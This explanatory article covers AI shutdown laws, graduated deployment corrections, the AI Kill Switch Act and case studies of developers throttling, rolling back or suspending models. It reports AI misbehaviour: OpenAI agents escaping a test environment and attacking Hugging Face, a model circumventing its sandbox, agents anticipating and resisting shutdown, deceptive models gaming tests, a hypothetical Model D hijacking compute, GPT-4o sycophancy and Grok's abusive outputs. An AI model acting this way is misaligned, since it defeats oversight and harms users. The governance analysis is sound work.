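# Laws requiring an AI shutdown capability, with responses scaled to the severity of risk

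## What it means to require that an AI system can be stopped

An AI shutdown requirement legally obliges the company responsible for an AI system to keep a working means of stopping it. Proposals mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Some would also let a government order the company to stop a model. Several add milder measures that let engineers or officials slow a model down, or switch off one of its abilities while the rest keeps running. Politicians and journalists tend to call all of these measures a "kill switch."

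In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system. One of them, the European Union's AI Act, requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or something similar. Perez found no AI-specific instrument in the United States that gives anyone the power to halt a system already in operation.

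Interest in shutdown requirements has grown because companies now sell agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human involvement. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

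### The path of a request

What "stopping" an AI system means depends on where in the system someone intervenes. For example, a hospital technician might ask a hosted frontier model to find the fault in scheduling software. A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls or contracts for, and users reach it over a network. The technician's request passes through several checkpoints before it is answered, and the developer can act at each of them.

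The first place a developer can cut off access is the user's account. When a technician logs in, or a hospital's software sends a key, the developer's system checks it, so blocking the account stops that user without affecting anyone else. The developer can also cut off everyone except a list of approved users, such as emergency services. Both approaches depend on knowing who the users are. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) point out in *Deployment corrections* that paying customers are fairly easy to identify, while people who reach the model through another company's product are harder to tell apart.

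The request then arrives at the interface, which may be a chat page or a channel for other software (an API). The interface is the natural place for throttling, which means limiting how fast, how often or with how much computing power people can use a model. A cap on requests per hour would delay the technician without changing the model, but it could badly hamper someone running thousands of automated requests. Developers can also throttle after this point by assigning fewer machines to the model.

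Many developers place classifiers, smaller programs that sort requests by subject or risk, between the interface and the model. These allow a capability restriction, which disables or filters one thing a model can do while the rest stays available. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had classifiers that diverted requests touching cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. An innocent user such as the hospital technician may therefore get the weaker model's answer, because a request to find a fault in software can look much like a request to find a way into it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad. Filters can also catch dangerous text after the model has produced it, and a developer can cut the model's access to tools such as a web browser.

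The inference servers come next. They run the trained model to produce outputs, a process called inference, and without it the technician gets no answer. A suspension temporarily stops a model or some users' access to it. The developer can suspend access at the interface while the servers stay on, so the suspension is quick to reverse. A shutdown goes further and stops inference for everyone. In the most extreme case, staff disconnect power to the part of the data center that hosts the model.

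Each server must load a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, into memory before it can answer requests. In a rollback, the developer loads the weights of an earlier version and sends requests to that version instead. The technician still gets an answer, though it may be worse. Rollback works only if the developer has kept an earlier version that does not share the problem. O'Brien and colleagues suggest also withdrawing earlier versions when it is unclear whether going back would help.

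O'Brien and colleagues call all these measures deployment corrections, meaning any restriction a developer places on a model after release in response to a danger. How useful they are to the technician depends heavily on whether the hospital has a backup system, an older model or a human procedure that can take over when the developer restricts the main model. Scheduling software can usually wait a day, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that in certain industries an abrupt shutdown may itself lead to loss of life, which is the main practical reason for having measures milder than a full shutdown.

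An AI agent repeatedly sends a request to a model, carries out the action in the reply and sends back the result, sometimes for hours. Someone who wants to stop it can therefore block the permissions it uses to act, or stop the model itself. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes "Agent Kill Switch," a commercial product from the Salesforce subsidiary MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the agent's credentials. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to get around it.

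Stopping inference prevents an agent from making further decisions, but a program it has already started on someone else's computer will keep running. Perez treats this as one of two features that distinguish agents from older machines, which usually do stop when they are shut off. The other is that a capable agent can work out how its operators plan to halt it and act to prevent that. Perez therefore concludes that the law should rely on controls outside the agent, which do not need its cooperation. Most of the measures above qualify, since an account check or a power supply does not depend on how the model behaves. Retraining a model to avoid a dangerous subject does not qualify, because the safeguard is then part of the model it is supposed to restrain.

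### Three legal instruments under one name

A law about stopping AI can include three kinds of provision. A shutdown capability duty is a legal duty to keep the technical means of stopping a system, whether or not anyone orders its use. A power to issue emergency orders lets the government instruct a developer to restrict or stop a system. A matching rule sets which measure applies to which danger, usually based on how severe the harm would be and how soon it would come.

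People often conflate the duty to have a shutdown capability, the power to order a shutdown, and the scaling of responses to risk. The announcement of the federal bill, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), puts the duty, the power and a "graduated response framework" under one label. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) deals with them in separate provisions, and they are separable.

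Suppose criminals have started using a company's hosted model to break into hospital computers, and some hospitals use the same model to defend themselves.

- A country has enacted only the duty. The company must be able to stop the model within an hour, and it passes the test every year. Its managers look at the break-ins, decide that the risk is tolerable and leave the model running. They have broken no law, and no official can overrule them.
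- A country has enacted only the order power. A minister orders the company to cut off users in the region where the attacks originate. Nobody ever required the company to build a way of separating users by region, so it can obey only by turning the model off for everyone, including the hospitals that rely on it for defense.
- A country has enacted only the matching rule. Any company that restricts a model must choose the measure from an official schedule: throttling for suspicious use, a capability restriction for confirmed break-ins, shutdown if lives are at risk. The company knows exactly what a proper response would look like. It need not have built the controls, though, and no official can make it act.

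Something close to the middle case happened on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running. No AI statute had required the company to be able to disable its models, and none set out when such an order was justified. Within days, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but denied that a narrow way around the safeguards was reason enough to recall a model used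 by hundreds of millions of people.

There is some evidence that the duty and the order power address different failures. Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently classify some 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that Perez retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the reason varied with the kind of harm. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone usually had the practical ability to intervene but no clear authority to do so. For vehicles, robots and autonomous systems, the technical capacity to intervene was mostly missing. An order power would mainly help where authority is missing, and a capability duty where technical capacity is. This evidence is only suggestive for frontier models, since many of the incidents involve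 quite different technology and deciding what could have stopped a past incident takes a lot of guesswork.

A matching rule is probably the hardest of the three to write, because it has to settle questions of evidence as well as proportion. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) argues that current proposals are dangerously unclear about who can order a shutdown, what it covers and when it is justified. Perez adds the question of whose knowledge counts. In June 2026 the government and Anthropic had both seen a demonstration of the bypass, but they disagreed about how much it mattered. A rule requiring shutdown for "severe" danger would not have resolved that dispute. It would also have to specify who judges severity and what evidence is required.

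### Stopping, deleting and copies held elsewhere

Stopping an AI model does not destroy it, although the term "kill switch" suggests otherwise. When the servers stop running the model, its weights remain in storage as a file that the developer can load again later. Deletion destroys that file and any backups, after which the model can be restored only by training it again, which is extremely expensive for a frontier model. O'Brien and colleagues list "powering off" and "decommissioning" as separate measures, and only decommissioning involves destroying data or equipment.

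Deleting a model's weights is also a poor way to stop it quickly. A server that has already loaded them into memory can keep answering requests after someone erases the stored file, so staff would still have to stop inference.

Investigators may need a stopped model to find out what went wrong, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require a company that receives an emergency order to preserve the weights and the model's operating records. Keeping the weights also makes mistakes reversible. Anthropic returned Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1, 2026, after training a classifier to block the bypass that had prompted the order. It could not have done so if it had deleted the model in June. However, somebody can restart or steal a stored model.

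Theft matters because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines. Their requests don't pass through the developer's accounts, interface, filters or servers, so none of the controls described above apply. The copy will keep working even if the developer shuts down its entire service.

How serious this is depends on who has the copy. A developer knows which cloud companies host its model under contract and can arrange in advance for them to stop on request. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to take particular care over partners who have access to weights. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, cannot be recalled, because the developer does not know who has copies and cannot reach them. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their proposal because, they argue, the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Stolen weights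 present much the same difficulty, and the holder is also likely to be hiding.

A leak can even force a company to shut down a different model. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a case in which the weights of a powerful model leak and people use it to devise prompts that defeat the filters on another company's hosted model. That company withdraws its own model until it can repair the filters, but it cannot withdraw the leaked one.

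Governments can stop AI systems in somewhat more situations than developers can, because they can act on the hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as technically relatively straightforward if the AI system is confined to data centers. Officials can order a known data center to switch off whatever it is running. To stop a copy running elsewhere, they would first have to find the machines, and the paper gives only an initial list of ways to do so, such as tracking a system by its internet address. A shutdown law is therefore most effective for hosted models whose weights have stayed where the developer put them.

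### Timeline

- September 30, 2023: O'Brien, Ee and Williams, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, publish their proposal for deployment corrections.
- September 29, 2024: California's governor vetoes S.B. 1047, a bill with a "full shutdown" requirement that, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York leave out.
- June 12, 2026: The US Commerce Department issues the export-control order that leads Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
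- July 23, 2026: Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduce the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917.
- December 2026: The bill, which Broadband Breakfast placed in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, still awaits passage, and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress convenes on January 3, the date given by Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*.

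## The 2023 proposal for deployment corrections

In September 2023 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a paper by O'Brien and colleagues that gives the fullest early account of how to match a restriction to a danger. The later AI Kill Switch Act uses the paper's central term, "deployment corrections." In 2023 most work on catastrophic risk from AI concerned tests before release, and very little public work covered what a developer should do if a released model proved dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues agreed that prevention should come first, but they wanted a contingency plan for when it failed. They based the plan's outline on the guide to computer security incidents published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

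The proposal mainly addresses catastrophes, loosely defined as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order. Many of its measures would also suit much smaller problems, such as one abusive customer.

### Why testing before release is not enough

Testing will probably miss some dangers. Methods for assessing models were immature in 2023, and a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can try in advance. Some failures can occur only after deployment, such as when a model interacts badly with another company's system or criminals find a use for it that no tester imagined. Other harms build up slowly, for example when job losses weaken a critical industry. A deceptive model might even detect a test and behave well until it ends.

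The other source of danger is improvement after release. People can make an existing model more capable by connecting it to tools, writing software that lets it plan and act in a loop, or automating the search for better prompts. Developers also ship small updates, and may not assess each one as carefully as the original. A new base model takes months to build, but these changes can arrive quickly. A model that passed its tests fairly may therefore be much more capable a few weeks later, and a law that required checks only at release would not cover these changes.

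### Five kinds of restriction

O'Brien and colleagues sort the available measures into five categories, drawing heavily on a list of safety controls in an earlier 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and others.

| Family | What the developer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block particular people or groups, or admit only an approved list | Disable the account of someone designing a pathogen |
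| Frequency limits | Cap the number of prompts, calls to other software, users or applications | Slow down the mass production of misinformation |
| Capability restrictions | Filter outputs, shorten the text a model can consider at once, stop customers from training it further, limit its autonomy | Filter out viral genome sequences |
| Use-case restrictions | Forbid high-stakes applications, offer only narrow versions, cut off tools | Bar customers from using the model to drive cars |
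| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power, destroy it or bar its return | Withdraw a model whose filters no longer work |

Use-case restrictions are probably the hardest to enforce, because a developer can read a request without knowing what the customer will do with the answer. To enforce a ban on high-stakes applications, the developer has to check who its customers are and what they are building.

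Shutdown takes four forms: full market removal (withdrawing the model from customers), powering off, decommissioning, and a moratorium, which bars the developer from releasing the model again until an independent review approves it. These forms can be combined. A moratorium would normally accompany one of the others, since it only restricts re-release and doesn't stop copies that are already running.

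Developers can choose among the five families of measures and need not work through them from the mildest to the most severe. Filtering suits a danger such as pathogen design, where one answer may be enough to do the damage. An hourly cap would hardly help there, but it suits harm that grows with volume. Developers can also combine measures. They might let outside auditors retrain the full model while everyone else gets a restricted version, or limit the model's autonomy only in high-stakes applications.

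O'Brien and colleagues grade responses partly by severity, recommending a low threshold for mild ones such as filtering and a high one for shutdown. Later writing leans further toward a scale. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up from the same institute, places the measures "on a spectrum," and an article in Tech Policy Press (2024) calls shutdown a last resort. This ordering is reasonable as a description of how disruptive each measure is, but it could be dangerous as a procedure, because a company that felt bound to try every milder measure first would lose time on some that could not work.

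### Preparation: triggers, authority and fallbacks

The process for using these tools has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Most of the difficult decisions belong to the first.

A developer begins with threat models, which are accounts of how a particular catastrophe could happen, and sets a threshold and a planned response for each. In O'Brien and colleagues' biological weapons example, the threshold is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or to design a harmless organism by similar means. The developer then holds an emergency meeting and decides to restrict the model to approved, safety-critical users. Everyone else goes back to the previous generation of the model until engineers fix the problem.

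The paper suggests putting one person or team in charge of the whole process, perhaps a security operations center, the team that monitors a company's systems around the clock. It leaves each company to decide exactly how to divide the authority to act, but offers some principles. Automatic measures make sense when a person would be too slow and the harm would be irreversible, such as when a model is about to output a pathogen design or someone is copying its weights. Nuclear plants and stock exchanges already have automatic shutdowns for similar reasons. People still need the authority to act when no threshold has been crossed, because nobody can list every danger beforehand.

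A company can also give many employees the authority to intervene. Toyota let any worker on the production line pull a cord to pause it, and Amazon lets customer-service staff withdraw a defective product from sale. An AI company's plan could similarly let fairly junior staff stop a model without waiting for an executive. The plan should be as binding as possible, through software that acts automatically or penalties for ignoring it. O'Brien and colleagues note that American nuclear and chemical plants must file emergency or security plans with the government, and suggest that AI developers could face a similar duty.

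A developer and its safety-critical customers should agree on a fallback system before anything goes wrong. The customer might keep its access through an approved list, return to an earlier model, switch to ordinary software or hand the work to people. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require such a plan and to permit the developer to restrict the model. They also warn that for decisions as grave as launching a nuclear weapon, it may be safer to keep AI out than to rely on a fallback.

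*SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, extends this advice to operators. It calls for manual or reduced service, coordination with the vendor and preservation of evidence. It also warns that late or poorly coordinated intervention can let failures spread from one system to another, so a hospital with a backup still needs to know when to switch to it.

### Monitoring, execution and recovery

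During monitoring, the developer keeps testing the released model, scans requests and replies for signs of danger, and collects reports from users, outside researchers and the press. Staff then separate real incidents from false alarms and from harmless activity such as an authorized security test. If alert thresholds are too sensitive, people learn to ignore the constant alerts and automatic systems withdraw models unnecessarily, but thresholds that are too lax may allow a catastrophe.

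Much of the necessary information lies outside the developer's systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides it into data on how companies build a model into their products, data on how people use those products, and reports of actual harm.

Execution begins once staff confirm a serious incident. They alert government agencies and other companies, judge the severity, apply a restriction and help critical customers switch to their fallbacks. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which limits the spread of harm, from remediation, which fixes the cause. If a user is designing a pathogen, disabling the account may contain the incident. If the design is already circulating, containment has failed, but restricting the model to approved users may still prevent a second case while engineers work on fixing the cause.

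In the recovery stage, the developer decides whether the model can return to service. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for a model that has shown it can cause catastrophe, with testing by outsiders where possible, and say some models should never return. The developer also tells its customers what happened, starting with the critical ones, offers refunds where appropriate, and investigates why its threat models missed the danger.

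The sequence is conventional in emergency planning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that China's Emergency Response Law has almost the same four phases. It starts with preventing emergencies and preparing for them, then moves to watching for warning signs, responding and rescuing people, and finally rebuilding.

### Why one scenario ends in throttling and another in removal

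O'Brien and colleagues test the framework on invented cases. In the first, Company A raises the limit on how many prompts customers can send each hour. Hobbyists have been building agents that run the model in a loop, but the old limit stopped them a few minutes into every hour. After the change, startups sell agents to the public. Journalists then find that opposition forces have used them to destabilize a small country's government. Other agents are stealing American chip secrets through hacking and targeted phishing, and nobody knows who controls them.

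Company A restores the cap, which stops agents from running without interruption. The model had a long record of safe commercial use, and the danger appeared when agents could run that way. The cap also works before anyone has identified the attackers, while blocking their accounts would require knowing who they are. A list drawn up in advance exempts emergency services and similar customers, and staff call critical customers missing from the list to arrange fallbacks. The company lifts the cap several months later, after finding the culprits and adding narrower restrictions.

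The second case is the leak described earlier, in which people use a stolen model, "OpenModel," to defeat the filters on Company C's more capable one. Company C automatically removes the users it catches, but it cannot repair the filters fast enough, and its model provides a process for developing airborne rabies. Throttling would achieve little, because even one complete answer is dangerous. The company considers keeping the model available to approved customers and testers, but rejects the idea because OpenModel is also good at hacking and attackers could use it to break into an approved account. The company therefore withdraws the model from everyone.

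Even this removal is temporary. Company C restores service after it obtains a copy of OpenModel, trains its detection systems against it and tests the fix. The choice between throttling and removal therefore depends more on whether a narrower restriction would work than on how bad the harm is.

A third case ends in an emergency shutdown. A user asks one running copy of Model D to develop a universal antiviral. The copy decides that it needs more computing power, intercepts requests meant for other copies and replaces them with parts of its own task. About 15% of replies between 1 and 2 a.m. are unrelated to what customers asked, rising to about 30% an hour later. When the share of unsatisfactory replies passes 3%, an automatic limit suspends the model for all but essential users.

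The 3% limit may be less sensitive than it looks, because only about a tenth of the stray replies reach a person who could mark them as unsatisfactory. If the 3% is a share of all replies, the limit would be reached only when roughly 30% had gone wrong.

The essential users keep getting stray replies, and by 5 a.m. the security team concludes that someone has hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team's leader follows the written plan and shuts the model down without further approval. The leader does not yet know that the model is responsible, but the scale of the problem and the unknown cause are enough to justify the shutdown. When the company learns the cause, it decides not to roll back to an earlier model until it knows whether earlier models behave the same way. This scenario was quite speculative in 2023, but it seems much less so since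 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026.

### Why a company might not stop its model

Stopping a model is expensive, and the cost rises as customers come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a science model, after three days in 2022, but few customers depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate much longer over a model that runs inside many other products. Withdrawing it would break those products, and their makers might switch permanently to a competitor. Some might have legal claims if their contracts guaranteed service. A company that expects these losses may set its threshold for shutdown too high, or never build the controls properly.

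Competition makes the problem worse. A company that withdraws a model loses money and reputation at once, while a rival with a similar model can keep operating and take its customers. An open-weight model may soon match the withdrawn one, which makes the withdrawal look pointless. Competition may also lead companies to release models too early and rely too much on correcting them afterward.

Recent evidence on voluntary restraint is discouraging. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Pausing development differs from withdrawing a product, but a company that does either gives up revenue to rivals.

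O'Brien and colleagues propose several ways to make it easier for a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Contracts can reserve the right to restrict it, set refunds in advance, and exempt emergencies from service guarantees. Companies could pool their losses in a mutual insurance fund, as shipowners do, with rules against free riding. Governments could offer financial incentives, set standards, or make a company liable if it fails to withdraw a dangerous model promptly. The private measures reduce the cost to a company that stops, but do little about a rival that keeps its model running. This is the best argument here for a legal duty. Contracts also don't fully protect customers from the harm of a shutdown, because a customer may promise to keep a backup and then build a poor one.

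Cloud companies could help when a developer cannot or will not act. They run most large AI deployments, know who rents their machines, and can switch off a model, including a leaked or open-weight one running at scale. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a direct line of communication between these companies and law enforcement.

### Extensions and criticisms

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) reintroduces something like a ladder of responses, but only for an AI that deliberately resists control. It distinguishes this from accidental loss of control, such as automated systems interacting too fast for people to follow. Accidents call for automatic circuit breakers that are easy to reset, because the trouble stops once the systems are disconnected. An adversary adapts, so the response has to escalate under human authority. The order of recovery also matters more, because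 officials who lift the restrictions before eliminating the threat are back where they started, possibly with hidden copies of the system on other machines. Under the 2023 framework, a company that mistook a deliberate attack for a fault might restore service too soon.

Another weakness is that the developer judges its own incident. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that the company has the fastest access to the evidence but also the strongest reasons to reach a convenient conclusion. Xiyue proposes that the company preserve its records and write a preliminary report, that an independent evaluator check the report, and that officials decide what trade-offs society should accept. Xiyue presents this proposal as an early draft for criticism. The process would be too slow for Model D, where the security team had hours, so it is probably better suited to deciding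 whether to keep or lift a restriction than whether to impose one.

There is also no agreed standard for lifting a restriction. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues listed the requirements for re-releasing a model as an open question. A 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, *openai has already ended an internal pause*, argues that it still is. OpenAI had paused internal use of a model that circumvented its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), and restored limited access after new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions in a replay of earlier incidents. The company gave its reasons but had published no standard that the safeguards had to meet. The post's literature review, done with Claude, found many rules about when to stop a model and almost none about when to resume. One partial exception is a scheme by Alaga and Schuett, which sets a higher bar for resuming than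 for stopping but does not define adequate safeguards for each danger.

Nobody has yet shown how well the measures work. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract and classify responses from 9,705 media reports of AI incidents. They found enough restrictions imposed after harm to create a separate category for them, which distinguishes limits on a system's features from limits on where people may use it. But they did not check whether companies carried out the measures they announced or whether those measures reduced the harm.

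Companies appear poorly prepared for incidents, although the evidence is indirect. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) reports that 92.7% of recorded incidents had no response plan. Public reports seldom describe a company's internal plans, so the true figure may be much lower. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Google DeepMind promised to review its risk categories at least once a year but did not explain how a danger discovered after release would prompt a new analysis. O'Brien and colleagues rely on that step to keep threat models current.

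Experts seem to regard planning as good value. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third among AI security priorities for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, a conflict they disclose.

The engineering may be harder than the 2023 paper suggests. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that O'Brien and colleagues focused mainly on corporate procedures, and that each of their five families of corrections raises unanswered questions about feasibility. It calls for ways to shut down a model without severely disrupting the services that depend on it. It also notes that corrections can make it harder for researchers to reproduce one another's results, because they need a model to stay available and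 unchanged.

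## Throttling, suspension and rollback by developers

Developers have restricted their own released models several times, mostly without a government order, and some of these episodes are documented well enough to follow day by day. The harm was always far smaller than the catastrophes O'Brien and colleagues had in mind, but the episodes are evidence about how quickly a company can act, what users lose when a model is restricted and whether the restriction solves the problem.

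| Episode | Restriction | From recognizing the problem to the first restriction | Did the problem end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chat, February 2023 | Throttling | Days | Probably, while the limits were tight |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | New instructions, then rollback | Hours | Yes, though a milder form may have remained |
| Grok, July 2025 | Suspension | Hours | Yes, by the company's account |
| Grok, January 2026 | User and capability restrictions | Unclear, but eight days after the surge began | No |

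### Microsoft shortens Bing chats

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers. A little over a week later, Microsoft's post *The new Bing & Edge* acknowledged that in conversations of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit its "designed tone." Microsoft thought long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to copy the user's tone. The company expected most users never to see the problem.

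Within days, Microsoft capped chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the system cleared the earlier conversation so that it would no longer affect the model's replies. The daily limit was ordinary throttling. The session limit was probably more effective, because it kept conversations too short for the known fault to appear.

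Microsoft argued that the limits would cause little disruption, since the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It did not say what share of chats ran past five turns, the ones the session limit cut short. Many testers asked for longer chats back. Within a week, Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day while it worked on how to bring back longer chats responsibly. By June 1, 2023, the limits had reached 30 and 300, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

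Microsoft's five-turn limit almost certainly worked at first, because the fault took fifteen turns to appear. The effect of later raising the limit is less clear, because Microsoft's posts don't give the rate of bad replies before or after. Microsoft said that internal testing would not typically produce such long, intricate sessions, which fits O'Brien and colleagues' argument that some failures appear only after release.

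### OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o

The rollback of April 2025 is the best documented of these episodes, although almost all of the detail comes from OpenAI. The company had updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a subtle change in its manner could affect many people.

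The update combined several changes to training that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

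The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly while they prepared a full rollback. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

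OpenAI's experience is useful evidence for anyone writing a deadline into law. The company had a recent version ready, plenty of engineers and strong commercial reasons to hurry, and the replacement still took a day. Turning a model off is probably faster, since no other model has to take over its traffic, but a company that can meet a deadline only by turning its model off will leave its users without a replacement.

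The rollback disrupted users very little, because they went back to a version they had been using the week before. It removed the faulty update completely, but it may not have removed sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, which suggests that the earlier version was also sycophantic, though less so. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioral problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative.

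### xAI suspends Grok's replies

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly from an account on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, the account posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes when users had not prompted it to do so. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before had accidentally restored a set of old instructions. Staff noticed the replies in the morning and began to investigate. xAI disabled the chatbot on X after the update had been live for 16 hours.

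OpenAI had restored a known good version before it understood the fault. xAI's staff began looking for the cause while Grok was still running, and the company suspended the chatbot later that day. Staff removed parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered, and identified three passages. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to echo extremist posts. The company deleted the old code, reworked the system around it and published the new system prompt.

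Grok was answering users on X again within days, so the suspension deprived them of one service only briefly. xAI reported no recurrence of the fault. The repair was fairly easy because the fault was in written instructions, which engineers can read and delete. A fault in the model's weights would have taken longer to trace and might have required retraining.

Sixteen hours is quick compared with the other cases, but most of the damage from a public chatbot happens in the first hours. It is unclear from xAI's account why the company kept the chatbot running for several hours after staff saw the replies. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a plan that lets fairly junior staff stop a service before anyone knows the cause of the problem, which might have cut that time considerably.

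### xAI restricts Grok's image editing

The second and much worse Grok episode began in late December 2025, when users on X asked the chatbot to undress women and children in real photographs and it posted the results publicly. Requests surged on December 31, after Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to January 8, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualized images of women.

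The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, used a broader definition and reached a total of just over three million images, about 23,000 of them showing children. It extrapolated the figure for children from 101 such images in a random sample of 20,000.

xAI tried several restrictions over the next two weeks. On January 8 it limited image creation on X to paying subscribers, a change that Nolan (2026) dates to January 9, when Grok's account announced it. The stated purpose, according to DW, was to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. About a week later the company blocked all users, including subscribers, from using Grok's account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It also blocked the generation of such images on X in places where they are illegal.

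The first of these measures restricted who could use the tool without changing what it could do. Conger and colleagues found that it sharply cut the number of images. But it also took the tool away from people who had used it harmlessly, while subscribers could still use it to undress strangers in images. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that people without subscriptions could still edit images too. The later block targeted the harmful use directly but did not cover Grok's own app and website.

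Grok still produced the images when tested after the block. Nine journalists tried it for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), often telling it that the person in the photograph had not consented. According to the security company Malwarebytes, which summarized the results, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts, and with 29 of 43 in a second round five days later. Competing systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts. An effective restriction was therefore technically possible, and xAI had either not built one or not applied it everywhere.

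The problem persisted into the summer. According to Social Media Today, Wired checked hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens that led to sexualized images or videos, some made without the subject's consent. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on June 12, five months after the restrictions, that Grok was still hosting sexualized deepfakes.

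These restrictions were hardly voluntary. On January 2, before the first of them, India's IT ministry ordered X to take corrective action on Grok, including restricting sexualized content. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok. PBS reports that press inquiries at first received only the reply "legacy media lies." X also had a commercial reason to delay restrictions. Its head of product said on January 6 that the previous few days had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, although he did not mention the images.

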